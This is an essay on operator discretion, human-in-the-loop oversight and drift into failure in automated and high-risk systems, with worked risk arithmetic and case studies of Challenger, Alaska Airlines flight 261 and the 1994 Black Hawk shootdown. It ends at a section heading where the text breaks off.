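# Operator discretion, procedural drift and accountability in automated systems with a human in the loop

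## The operator's place in an automated system, and the terms needed to discuss it

An operator is a person who runs, supervises or approves the actions of an automated system during use. Examples include a technician in a refinery control room, a pilot flying on autopilot, a welfare adviser who receives a computer's classification of each applicant, and a programmer who lets an AI agent edit files. In all these jobs the machine does most of the routine work. The operator sets its targets, watches it, approves or rejects some of its actions, and takes over when it fails. Operators also have some freedom, by rule or in practice, to choose how closely they follow the procedure or the machine's recommendation. This freedom is called operator discretion. It lets operators cope with situations nobody planned for, but it also lets everyday practice move away from the procedure that the responsible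 authority reviewed and accepted.

The basic unit of automatic control is the control loop, and most homes have one in their heating system. A resident sets the thermostat to a target temperature, such as 20°C, which engineers call the set point. A sensor measures the air temperature, and a controller starts the boiler if the room is colder than the set point and shuts it off once the room is warm enough. This is a loop because the boiler's effect on the room returns to the controller through the sensor and determines the next action. A boiler on a plain timer has no return path, so it runs for its set time however warm the room is.

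The resident still has to choose the temperature, here 20 degrees, notice when the radiators are cold, work out whether the boiler or a valve is at fault, and switch the system off. In *Automation*, the engineer Thomas Sheridan divides the supervision of machines into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. These take a few minutes a year in a house but are a full-time job in a chemical plant, where many loops run at once.

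### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop if the system's output takes effect only after that person acts or approves. A thermostat that had to wait for the resident to press a button each time before it fired the boiler would put the resident in the loop. An ordinary thermostat leaves the resident on the loop, because it acts by itself while the resident can watch and intervene. If nobody watches or can intervene, people are out of the loop. Much of this vocabulary comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a 2012 Human Rights Watch definition of "human-in-the-loop weapons" as robots that select targets and deliver force only on a human command.

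Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a sharper test based on what happens if the person does nothing. A person in the loop is a gate, whose inaction stops the process, while a person on the loop is a switch, who can redirect a process that otherwise continues. Two confirmation screens may look almost alike, but if the operator has left the room, the one that waits for a "yes" blocks the action and the one that allows a few seconds for a "no" lets it go ahead. A person whose signature is compulsory is in the loop even if they never read the document, so the term doesn't imply attention or competence. Laws that require human oversight, such as the EU's AI Act, require more than a position in the chain. One person can also hold several positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a car that changes lanes only after the driver confirms, chooses its own route unless the driver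 overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene.

Industry seems to be moving from a human in the loop, who must approve the system's actions, towards a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can stop it. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described a human in the loop as the current default, and many expected people to move onto the loop as confidence in the systems grew. One exception was defence surveillance, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions however capable the technology becomes.

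Some researchers would drop the loop metaphor altogether. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point out that the loop in control engineering was a real circuit, in which information flows from sensors to a controller, instructions flow back to the machinery, and a human can sit on that path. A system that scores loan applications has no such circuit, because it draws information from many places and the outcome of its decision does not routinely return to them. Everyday usage adds to the confusion, since keeping a colleague "in the loop" means informing them, usually without expecting them to do anything. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language that invokes human involvement to make a system look as good as possible. They accept that a true loop exists where people's corrections train a learning system, but its purpose is to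 improve the model, not to oversee individual decisions.

They also cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which combinations of humans and AI performed worse than the better of the two alone. That is a demanding comparison. The finding refutes the claim that adding a reviewer automatically improves decisions, but it doesn't show whether a reviewer catches errors that would otherwise go through.

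The objection applies more to the phrase "human in the loop" than to the distinctions behind it. Baum and Laux agree that the spatial metaphor obscures a good deal, and their concepts of a gate and a switch don't depend on it. The phrase also has several meanings. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where human interactions become training data. A company that promises "a human in the loop" could mean any of these.

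### Why people keep the hardest tasks

Designers leave discretion to operators partly because nobody can write instructions for every situation. Some instructions are wrong for the case at hand. *Human factors*, guidance from Australia's offshore energy regulator, NOPSEMA, mentions a procedure that would trip (shut down) the plant if workers followed it correctly. *Managing human reliability*, from the Department of Mines and Petroleum, another Australian regulator, has a separate category for jobs that people cannot finish by strictly following the rules. Trade unions have long made use of this through the work-to-rule, in which employees do exactly what the written rules require and nothing more, and the organisation slows down or stops although nobody has disobeyed.

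In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument that designers who regard people as unreliable automate every task they know how to, leaving the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support. The two most important of these tasks are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced process operators moved a plant to a new output level smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones repeatedly overshot and undershot the target. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become inexperienced again. Yet a takeover usually comes when something unusual has already happened and the task needs more skill than normal. The operator also lacks current knowledge of the plant's state. Operators of manual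 plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who must intervene suddenly has no time to do this.

Monitoring is no easier. According to vigilance research that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can take over the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a company installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

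Bainbridge's remedies included a short period of manual control in every shift and practice on simulators, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Her short paper on process plants and flight decks argues from a few earlier studies and cases she knew of, such as a plant where operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. It does not measure how fast skills decay. Mitchell and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI agents and describe the evidence there as still emerging.

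Another difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The radiologists' accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, and even experienced radiologists were affected.

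### The written procedure and the work people do

Safety researchers distinguish the procedure as written from the work as done. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) call these "work-as-imagined" and "work-as-done". Work-as-imagined is the set of assumptions people have about how they or others should do a job, and a written standard records some of them. Hollnagel and Dekker hold that there will always be a gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done.

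A workaround is an informal method of getting past an obstacle that a system or procedure creates. One example comes from operating theatres that had received new equipment for monitoring heart patients. The screen as supplied did not let anaesthetic teams follow rapid changes in blood pressure, so before each operation technicians plugged in the cables, labelled every channel, zeroed the sensors, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale and opened that window. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, though they had to rebuild it every time.

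A workaround is one kind of departure, which is any action that differs from the approved procedure, whether or not it causes harm. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, sorts human failures by intention. A slip is an unintended action, such as pressing the wrong button. A mistake is an intended action based on a wrong judgement. HPOG's *Human error and non compliance*, written for the oil and gas industry, describes a tanker driver who expects to load 4,500 litres but sees the flow stop at 3,400 because the overfill protection has activated. The driver checked the compartments beforehand, so he or she suspects a faulty probe or a failed pump and may override the protection without investigating further. If the compartment was in fact full, the diagnosis was a mistake but the override was deliberate, so the same event belongs in two categories.

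Routine departures from procedure are deliberate, and most people in the workplace make them. NOPSEMA gives the example of office staff who use the fire escape stairs to move between floors, against the rules. Sabotage is also deliberate but is meant to cause damage, for example by disabling a pump to wreck it. HSE regards sabotage as rare and says most people who break procedures are trying to get the job done.

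In a sanctioned override, the operator uses authority granted by the rules to replace or cancel the machine's output. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers had the authority to change the result. The EDPS reports that advisers had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Such conditions can leave operators with almost no discretion in practice, even when the rules grant it.

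Whether a departure counts as a failure is more contentious. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that breaking the rules can be safer than following them, particularly in situations the rules did not anticipate. Their claim does not establish how often departures help or harm. NOPSEMA classes a violation as human error only if it fails to achieve its aim or has unwanted effects. Under that definition, luck alone may put two workers who skip the same check in different classes. Judging by outcome also hides the departures most likely to spread, since people have little reason to stop taking a shortcut that causes no trouble. NOPSEMA warns that a one-off departure can become routine if nobody corrects the conditions behind it. This is a first step in the movement towards the limits of safety that the engineer Jens Rasmussen modelled in the 1990s.

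### Accountability, cause, liability and blame

When people ask who was responsible for an accident, they can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion that they had no reason to expect. If this person is a plant operator, the operator is causally responsible, because flipping the switch set off the explosion. Legal liability concerns whether a court can make the operator or the employer pay compensation or suffer a penalty, which varies between jurisdictions. Blame concerns whether anger or condemnation would be fair. Neal Tognazzini (2013) warns in *Responsibility* that people easily confuse these meanings. A guest who knocks over a vase has caused the damage, but a host who asks who is responsible usually wants to know whose fault it was.

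Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For the plant operator, the forum might be an employer, an inquiry or a court. Consequences need only be possible, and the forum may approve of what the actor did. Publishing the control-room records would not by itself make anyone accountable, because transparency does not oblige any particular body to examine them.

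An operator can be accountable without deserving blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a justification, which shows that the conduct was not faulty, from an excuse, which admits the fault but gives a reason to withhold blame, such as ignorance that the person could not reasonably have overcome. The operator may deserve blame only if they can offer neither.

Bovens wrote about public officials in the European Union, but the actor in the definition can also be an organisation. A manufacturer may have to account for a confusing display, or an employer for a staffing level that left no time for checks. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) asks who must account to whom, for what conduct and with what consequences. It cautions against holding the visible operator responsible when boards, suppliers or specialist teams had effective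 control.

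## How small departures from procedure become normal and add up

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) sets out the standard model of how everyday practice moves towards danger. Jens Rasmussen first designed control and safety systems for hazardous plants at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. Accident records led him to look beyond the equipment to the operators, then to the managers who set the operators' working conditions, and then to the regulators above them. He concluded that separate studies of each level could not explain large accidents, because people at every level were adapting to commercial pressure at the same time.

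### A space with three boundaries

People who write instructions usually have one task in mind, but workers have several under way and must fit them together. Rasmussen thought this helped explain why actual work differs from written procedures, as studies he cited had found even among nuclear plant operators. He pictured the possible ways of working as a space. *Going Solid*, which applies his model to patient safety, calls an organisation's current position in that space its operating point.

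The space has three boundaries. The organisation cannot pay its way beyond the boundary of economic failure, and the staff cannot keep up beyond the boundary of unacceptable workload. People may lose control of the process beyond the third, the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, or safety boundary. An accident may follow if they cannot get back across it.

Practice varies within the space from day to day, for example when a shift is short of staff or a delivery is late. Rasmussen compared this variation to Brownian motion, the random movement of particles in a gas. The variation has no overall direction, but two steady pressures, which Rasmussen called gradients, also move the operating point. Workers discover which variations take less effort, and managers press for the ones that cost less. These gradients move work away from the boundaries of overwork and bankruptcy and towards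 the remaining boundary, that of safe operation.

His diagram has no numbers, but a simple random walk shows why even a weak pull matters. Suppose each change in practice moves the operating point one step at random, either towards the safety boundary or away from it, and the pull also moves it a tenth of a step towards the boundary. After 100 changes, the random steps have typically moved the point about 10 steps in one direction or the other, and the pull has moved it 10 steps towards the boundary. After 10,000 changes, the random movement is typically about 100 steps and the pull has added 1,000, so practice can move far towards the boundary without anyone intending it or taking a large step.

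A safety campaign can counter this drift, but in Rasmussen's view it works only while it lasts, because the pressure to save effort and money never stops.

### Why a single violation has no visible effect

Hazardous plants usually have several protective layers, an arrangement called defence in depth. A tank might have an alarm, an automatic shutdown, a relief valve and a containment wall, so that no single fault can cause a disaster. But this also means that if someone disables the alarm, production carries on as before. In an earlier paper, *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, Rasmussen contrasted this with driving through Paris in the rush hour. Drivers survive because they see the effects of their slips immediately and correct them, whereas a worker who weakens one layer of a well-defended plant sees only the time saved.

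How far one person can safely depart from procedure therefore depends on what other people have done to the other layers, which that person usually cannot see. Rasmussen illustrated this with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Added equipment, overloaded lorries and excess passengers had made the ship less stable. The company had also transferred it to the Zeebrugge route, where a different berth changed the docking procedure, and managers kept the crew under time pressure. Separate departments and firms made these decisions, each trying to save money in its own area, and none of them could see how the decisions combined.

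Rasmussen argued that because nearly everyone departs from the rules somewhere, an investigator can easily find someone close to the accident who broke a rule by following established practice, and that this person is then likely to be punished. He thought this explained why accident reviews so often name human error as a determining factor, in 70 to 80% of cases by his figure. He also argued that if the person who broke the rule had acted correctly, some other ordinary variation would probably have triggered the accident later.

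### Four barriers and four crews

In an invented example, a plant has four barriers, each looked after by its own crew, and an accident happens only if all four fail in the same run. Each barrier fails 1 time in 100, and an accident costs $100 million. If the failures are independent, the chance of an accident is (1/100)^4, or 1 in 100 million, and the expected cost is $1 a run. Any crew can save $200 a run by relaxing its barrier, for instance by skipping a check, but this raises that barrier's failure rate to 1 in 10.

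| Barriers relaxed | Chance of an accident per run | Expected accident cost per run | Cost added by the latest crew | Net result of that crew's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million | $1 | | |
| One | 1 in 10 million | $10 | $9 | $191 gain |
| Two | 1 in 1 million | $100 | $90 | $110 gain |
| Three | 1 in 100,000 | $1,000 | $900 | $700 loss |
| Four | 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,800 loss |

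All four crews take the same shortcut for the same saving. The third and fourth relax their barriers only because they believe the others are intact, in which case each would add just $9 in expected accident costs. Their reasoning is sound but relies on outdated information. With all four barriers relaxed, the crews together save $800 a run and add $9,999 in expected accident costs.

The crews acted in that order by chance. Once all four have relaxed their barriers, restoring any one costs $200 and removes $9,000 of expected loss, so it is hard to say that the fourth crew is more to blame than the first. The example also gives some support to discretion, because on these figures the plant is better off with two relaxed barriers than with none. A manager who enforced every check would waste about $300 a run, provided that $100 million covers the harm an accident would do.

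Even the worst state can look like a success for years. If the plant makes one run a day with all four barriers relaxed, it has about a 70% chance of getting through ten years without an accident. The accounts for those years will show the $2.9 million the crews saved but not the expected accident cost of $36.5 million.

Multiplying the four failure rates is valid only if the barriers fail independently, meaning that one barrier's failure makes another's no more likely. Rasmussen pointed out that the very low accident probabilities of defence in depth depend on this assumption. Suppose a power cut disables all four barriers at once in one run in a million. The expected accident cost with every check in place is then $101 a run instead of $1. If the barriers always failed together, they would protect no better than a single barrier, and the expected cost would be $1 million a run.

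Pressure that acts on every crew at the same time is also dangerous. Suppose an auditor finds that each barrier is relaxed on half of all runs, which gives it an average failure rate of 5.5%. If the crews relax their barriers independently, the expected accident cost is about $915 a run. If they all relax them on the same runs, because the night shift is always short of staff, it is about $5,000. An auditor who inspects one barrier at a time would get the same results in both cases.

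How long a fault goes unnoticed also matters. A barrier that breaks once in 1,000 working runs, and stays broken for 10 runs before someone finds out, is out of action about 1% of the time. If less frequent inspections let the fault last 100 runs, the barrier is out of action about 9% of the time, even though it breaks no more often. For this reason Rasmussen expected more benefit from finding hidden errors sooner than from trying to make them rarer.

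### What a clean record can show

People who have relaxed a check often defend the change by pointing out that nothing has happened since. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of runs. If each run has an accident probability *p*, the chance of *n* harmless runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest accident probability that still has a 5% chance of producing that record. For large *n* it is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost 3. So 300 harmless runs give a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 100 on the accident probability per run.

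After ten years of harmless daily runs, 3,650 in all, the bound falls to about 1 in 1,200. The plant with four relaxed barriers has a true rate of 1 in 10,000, but ten harmless years are not enough to distinguish that rate from one eight times higher. The plant would need 30,000 harmless runs, or 82 years, to show that the rate was no worse than 1 in 10,000, and 300 million to confirm the original design figure of 1 in 100 million. Operators can learn almost nothing from experience about events this rare, although they can learn a great deal about events that happen every week.

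Even these bounds hold only if the risk stays constant, and during drift it doesn't. If the fourth crew relaxed its barrier 100 days ago, the earlier years of harmless runs took place in a safer plant. Only the last 100 runs count, and they give an upper bound of 3 in 100. A long record is most reassuring, and can mislead the most, when practice has been changing slowly. Heino et al. (2024) use "false sense of safety" to mean feeling safe while neglecting the possibility of ruin, a loss from which recovery is impossible.

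### Near misses that people count as successes

Sometimes a run does give a warning. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines near misses as events that had a real chance of ending in disaster but by luck did not. In the four-barrier plant, a run in which three barriers fail and the fourth holds is about 900 times more likely if all four are relaxed than if all four are intact. Anyone who sees such a run should conclude that the plant is probably in a bad state, even though no harm was done.

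Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people draw that conclusion. In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager who had the near miss about the same as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from that of the manager whose mission failed. The participants judged the outcome and gave little weight to the role of luck.

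In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley tested how near misses affect later decisions. Participants planned daily operations using estimates of wheel damage, and the student participants earned payoffs. In one experiment, two groups read the same failure data, but one also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Dillon and Tinsley found that people with near-miss information chose a riskier option because the risk felt lower to them, though they had not necessarily revised their estimate of the probability of failure. A person can therefore quote the correct figure from a risk assessment and still act as if it were smaller, so repeating the figure in training may not help.

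In *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, Kirshner (2021) traces risky choices after near misses to base-rate neglect, in which people give too much weight to the details of the case in front of them and too little to how often such cases go wrong.

Near misses can also make people more cautious. In the 2012 experiments, people who interpreted a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risk afterwards, while people who interpreted it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. Tinsley and colleagues found this pattern among people with different levels of expertise, and in decisions about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. *Near-Miss Deterrence* similarly reports that, in two experiments with 2,049 participants, cheaters cheated less after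 a close call with punishment. People seem to become bolder after a close call when they take the good outcome as evidence that the danger was never great, and a crew whose shortcut has no visible effect has little reason to interpret the outcome differently.

### Normalization of deviance and drift into failure

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this process in a whole organisation. Her book on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* introduced the term "normalization of deviance". Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. According to Motherboard's *How mistakes were made*, the presidential commission on the accident found that NASA managers had known as early as 1977 that the rings performed poorly at low temperatures. Engineers later found damaged seals after several launches, though the damage was never enough to cause a catastrophe.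 Managers at NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Thiokol, classed the problem as an acceptable flight risk.

In Vaughan's account, the deviance was at first in the hardware, which was not behaving as its designers had intended. Engineers analysed the damage and judged it tolerable, the shuttle flew again, and its safe return seemed to confirm their judgement. They then judged the next case against the damage they had already accepted. People inside the organisation believed they were following its rules for handling risk, and only outsiders would have called the result deviant.

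Sidney Dekker uses the term "drift into failure" for a similar sequence in aviation, in which operations move gradually towards the edge of what is safe. His example in *Why we need new accident models* is Alaska Airlines flight 261, an MD-80 that crashed into the Pacific in 2000. On this type of aircraft, a motor turns a long screw in the tail, and a nut travelling along the screw tilts the horizontal stabiliser. Without enough grease, the nut's thread wears away, and once it has gone, the pilots can no longer control whether the nose points up or down.

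The manufacturer recommended greasing the screw every 300 to 350 flight hours. It later added a wear check, which measures the play between the nut and the screw. The intervals between greasings and between checks both grew longer.

| Date | Flight hours between greasings | Flight hours between wear checks |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's advice, 1960s | 300–350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
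| 1988 | 1,000 | 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 6,400 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | about 9,550 |

Each step made sense to the people who took it. In 1985, the airline's major maintenance checks took place every 2,500 hours. Measuring the wear at every check would have grounded aircraft more often than the manufacturer advised, so the airline measured it at every second check, which was less often than advised. Dekker stresses that nobody broke a rule and that the regulator agreed to the longer intervals. Each change to the procedure was approved, so drift into failure covers more than departures from an approved procedure.

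The greasing and wear-check intervals protected the same part. At the aircraft's last wear check, in 1997, the play was 0.040 inches, exactly the permitted limit. Six days and several shift changes later, after a second measurement showed less play, the airline returned the aircraft to service without replacing anything. Technicians did not have to record these measurements over time, so no one could follow the trend. Investigators later found no evidence of adequate greasing at the previous scheduled date, and the screw may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. At the original interval, one missed greasing would have left it without fresh grease for perhaps 700 hours, so the longer interval made an ordinary lapse far more dangerous.

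Dekker attributes much of this drift to an imbalance in feedback. An airline can immediately measure how much time and money it saves by greasing less often, but it cannot measure how much safety it has given up. Reporting systems don't correct the imbalance, because people report what they find unusual. The mechanic who last greased the screw had started wearing a head lamp because he often worked at night and had to reach through panels barely big enough for a hand. These conditions were an ordinary part of the job, so there was nothing to report. Dekker concludes that in very safe industries accidents follow normal work rather than incidents, so he doubts that more incident reporting would help much. This is a strong claim, and he bases it largely on one crash.

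### Is drift visible only in hindsight?

Critics object that these histories start from a known accident, so an investigator can pick out the decisions that led to it and present them as a steady progression. Other organisations may have extended intervals and relaxed checks just as often without an accident, but nobody writes their history. If the same change is called drift when a crash follows and efficiency when none does, the theory predicts nothing. Safety researchers have long had trouble interpreting this kind of evidence. Scott Sagan's collection of near misses with nuclear weapons can be read as evidence of how lucky the world has been or of how well the defences worked.

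Dekker accepts part of the objection. He writes that the flaws in flight 261's maintenance were easy to find after the crash but hard for insiders, or even the regulator, to recognise before it. He sees this as how drift works, but it also means his case cannot show how often such a series of steps ends in a crash.

The near-miss experiments avoid this problem because they compared groups that the researchers had given different information, so nobody had to reconstruct anyone's reasoning after a disaster. They support one step in the process, that a lucky outcome leads to a riskier choice, though over minutes instead of years. Another study, summarised by Design World, also avoids the problem because it used a database of in-flight anomalies from unmanned NASA missions between 1989 and 2010 instead of starting from one famous accident. It found that NASA was better at recognising near misses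 when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. Peter Madsen, one of the researchers, told BYU News, in *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, that employees are good at picking up what their managers really value. Since nobody assigned leaders to missions at random, other differences between the periods might explain part of the result.

Some drift is also visible as it happens. Motherboard reports that Thiokol engineers complained through official NASA channels before *Challenger* flew. Documents written before an accident, such as maintenance records, can also reveal drift. These documents can show whether practice had actually departed from procedure, though not that an accident was certain.

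A simulation model of Rasmussen's theory, published in 2021, uses system dynamics, a method that represents an organisation as quantities that change over time and feed back on one another. In a variety of scenarios, pressure to improve performance produced the drift that Rasmussen had described, until the simulated organisation was operating at very high risk of catastrophe. The forces he named are therefore enough to generate drift, which answers the suspicion that it is only a pattern storytellers impose on events. But the modellers built those forces in, so the simulation cannot show how strong they are in a real plant. Earlier simulations have similar limits. *Modelling and simulation of complex sociotechnical systems* found seven models of safety, including general theoretical exercises and a reconstruction of the 1992 Westray mine disaster in Canada.

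Another criticism is that the theory portrays adaptation too negatively. Erik Hollnagel, who with Dekker distinguished work-as-imagined from work-as-done, argues that most work goes well because people constantly adjust what they do. The same adjustments occasionally combine to cause an accident, but a manager who suppresses them to prevent accidents also loses their benefits. Accident reports cannot show how the benefits compare with the harm, because they leave out the times when an improvised solution prevented an accident.

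Rasmussen would have agreed with much of this. In his earlier paper he wrote that adaptation and the procedural changes it brings "neither can, nor should be avoided", and he cited research that traced high reliability to staff's ability to reorganise themselves. He also doubted that wider safety margins would last, since people tend to use them up, as drivers do with anti-lock brakes. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether people can tell a useful adjustment from a dangerous one while they are making it.

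Rasmussen proposed making the boundaries visible and letting people practise working near them. In the four-barrier plant, a board showing which barriers were currently relaxed would be enough to change the third crew's calculation, because the crew would weigh the $200 saving against $900 of added risk instead of $9. The board would not help if the crew's budget received the $200 while an insurer or the neighbours bore the cost of an accident. Such a board is also hard to provide when the barriers belong to separate organisations. Scott Snook developed the idea of practical drift from such a case, the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown, in which each unit had adapted its own rules.

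## The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown, where each unit had adapted its own rules

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, and a radar aircraft was in contact with both flights. The helicopter crews, fighter pilots, radar controllers and headquarters staff had each settled into their own ways of working, which had caused no major accident in about three years.

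### The rules for flying in the zone

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Iraqi army put down a Kurdish revolt, and hundreds of thousands of Kurds fled. The United States and its allies responded with Operation Provide Comfort, which brought aid and banned Iraqi aircraft north of the 36th parallel. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes how the operation controlled this no-fly zone. Fighters did most of the flying. The US Army's Black Hawk helicopters carried supplies and officials for a liaison office at Zakhu, a town just inside the zone.

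An AWACS, an aircraft carrying a long-range radar and a crew of controllers, circled over Turkey just north of the zone. The en-route controller handled aircraft going to and from the zone, and the zone controller handled those inside it. A senior director supervised both, and a surveillance team tracked unknown aircraft. Also aboard was the Airborne Command Element, an officer who represented the director of air operations and could stop an engagement. He was on the loop, because an attack would go ahead unless he intervened.

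Each military aircraft had a transponder, a radio device that answers a coded query from another aircraft. Mode I gave a general identification, with one code for Turkey and another for the zone. Mode II identified the individual aircraft, and Mode IV was encrypted, which made it a more reliable sign that an aircraft was friendly. Crews entering the zone were supposed to change their Mode I code and switch from the en-route radio frequency to the zone frequency.

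The Airspace Control Order contained the standing rules, and a daily Air Tasking Order listed flight times and codes. Under the standing rules, no other aircraft could enter the zone until fighters had swept it for hostile ones.

### The morning of 14 April

*A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*, by the Air Force lawyer Eflein, gives the timings. The Black Hawks crossed into Iraq at 6:12, reported to the AWACS and landed at Zakhu. At 6:54 they left for Irbil, much deeper in the zone than helicopters usually went, to introduce the liaison office's new commander to United Nations and Kurdish representatives. They told the AWACS where they were going but kept using the en-route radio frequency and the transponder code for Turkey. Mountains then interrupted their radar and transponder signals, and the helicopter symbol disappeared from the controllers' screens.

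The F-15s entered the zone at 7:20, and nobody told the pilots that friendly helicopters were ahead. Two minutes later the lead pilot reported a slow, low-flying aircraft on his radar. The zone controller had no radar contact at that position. Both pilots queried the aircraft's transponder without getting a lasting friendly response. When the lead pilot reported the position again, the controller answered "hits there", meaning he now had a radar contact. Eflein cites evidence that the controller's screen may have been showing a friendly transponder signal, for which the correct reply was "paints there".

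The lead pilot flew past at about 450 knots and, by his own account, looked at the helicopters for three or four seconds. He took them for Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq flew. The Black Hawks were carrying external fuel tanks, which resembled a Hind's weapon mounts. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman made a more distant pass and answered "tally two". The lead pilot took this as confirmation, but the wingman later testified that he had meant only that he saw two helicopters. At 7:30, eight minutes after the first radar contact, the lead pilot fired at one helicopter, and the wingman then fired at the other.

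### What each unit had changed, and why

The helicopters were in the zone before the fighter sweep because of an exception. Leveson, Allen and Storey report in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that the exception was official and was made because the helicopters flew to Zakhu often. Eflein writes that the Army crews did not know the rule applied to them, because they had been free to fly to Zakhu even on days when no fighters flew. On either account, nobody had told the fighter pilots about it.

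The Black Hawk crews also had a reason for using the en-route frequency. The operation's commander testified that staff had described this practice to him as a safety measure. Switching to the zone frequency would not by itself have let the helicopters talk to the F-15s, which had new anti-jamming radios that the Black Hawks lacked. The fighter pilots would also have had to turn off the anti-jamming mode. The Airspace Control Order required them to do this for several types of aircraft, but the Black Hawk was not on the list.

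Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely kept the code for Turkey inside the zone and that nobody had ever corrected them. The president of the Air Force's accident board concluded that the wrong code had prevented a Mode I response. A later Air Force analysis contradicted him, finding that with the settings the F-15 pilots described for some of their queries, their aircraft should have displayed any Mode I or II reply, whatever its code. No one has fully explained why the F-15 pilots got no steady Mode IV response either. The Black Hawk crews departed from procedure, but that may have had little to do with the deaths.

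The en-route controller was supposed to hand aircraft over to the zone controller at the border. AWACS crews did not do this with helicopters, which normally stayed close to the border and soon came back. Leveson and colleagues infer that the crews thought two handovers for such a short visit were inefficient. Nobody had written a procedure for helicopters, so the crews adapted the one for aeroplanes. Many also believed that the required Mode IV check at the border did not apply to helicopters.

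The senior director later said that once the helicopter symbol was no longer attached to a signal, he considered it more accurate to remove it. He explained that the crew assumed the helicopters had landed somewhere, and that a symbol in the wrong place would have misled commanders on the ground, who were watching the same picture.

The rules of engagement, which specify when crews may use force, had become simpler in briefings and in the pilots' minds. The full version required pilots to consider that an aircraft might be hard to identify, in distress or flown by a defector. The Airspace Control Order also required them to report any interception of an unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element. Many remembered the rules as permission to destroy any Iraqi military aircraft north of the 36th parallel. Eflein points out that this was close to what the rules permitted, since an aircraft's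 identity was enough to justify an attack even if it threatened nobody. She argues that the rules themselves had become too permissive. Iraq had last sent an aircraft into the zone 15 months before the shootdown, and its helicopters had stayed out since the ban began.

For routine helicopter flights, headquarters listed only "as required", because Army missions changed with each day's needs. That entry contained no useful information for fighter pilots, so it was not on the sheet they carried in the cockpit.

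The head of an F-16 squadron added protection by going out of his way to obtain the Army's flight plans, because F-16 pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The F-15s did not fly such low missions, and their squadron leader made no similar effort.

Most of these practices depended on a belief about what another unit knew or would do.

| Unit or person | Belief | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|
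| Black Hawk crews | The same Mode I code applied on both sides of the border | Fighters in the zone were looking for a different code |
| F-15 pilots | No friendly helicopters were in the zone | Two had entered about an hour before them |
| En-route controller | The helicopters would stay near the border | They were flying to Irbil, and he had not looked up the code name they gave for their destination |
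| Surveillance team | The other controllers tracked everything north of the 36th parallel | The other controllers thought surveillance tracked all unknown aircraft, as Air Force regulations required |
| Airborne Command Element | The pilots would ask for guidance before attacking | They announced the attack without asking |
| Operation's commander | Every fighter squadron received the helicopter schedule | F-16 pilots had it and F-15 pilots did not |

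The F-16 squadron's initiative contributed to the commander's mistake. He flew F-16s himself and saw the helicopter schedule at the squadron's briefings, so he assumed that the F-15 pilots had it too.

### Snook's theory of practical drift

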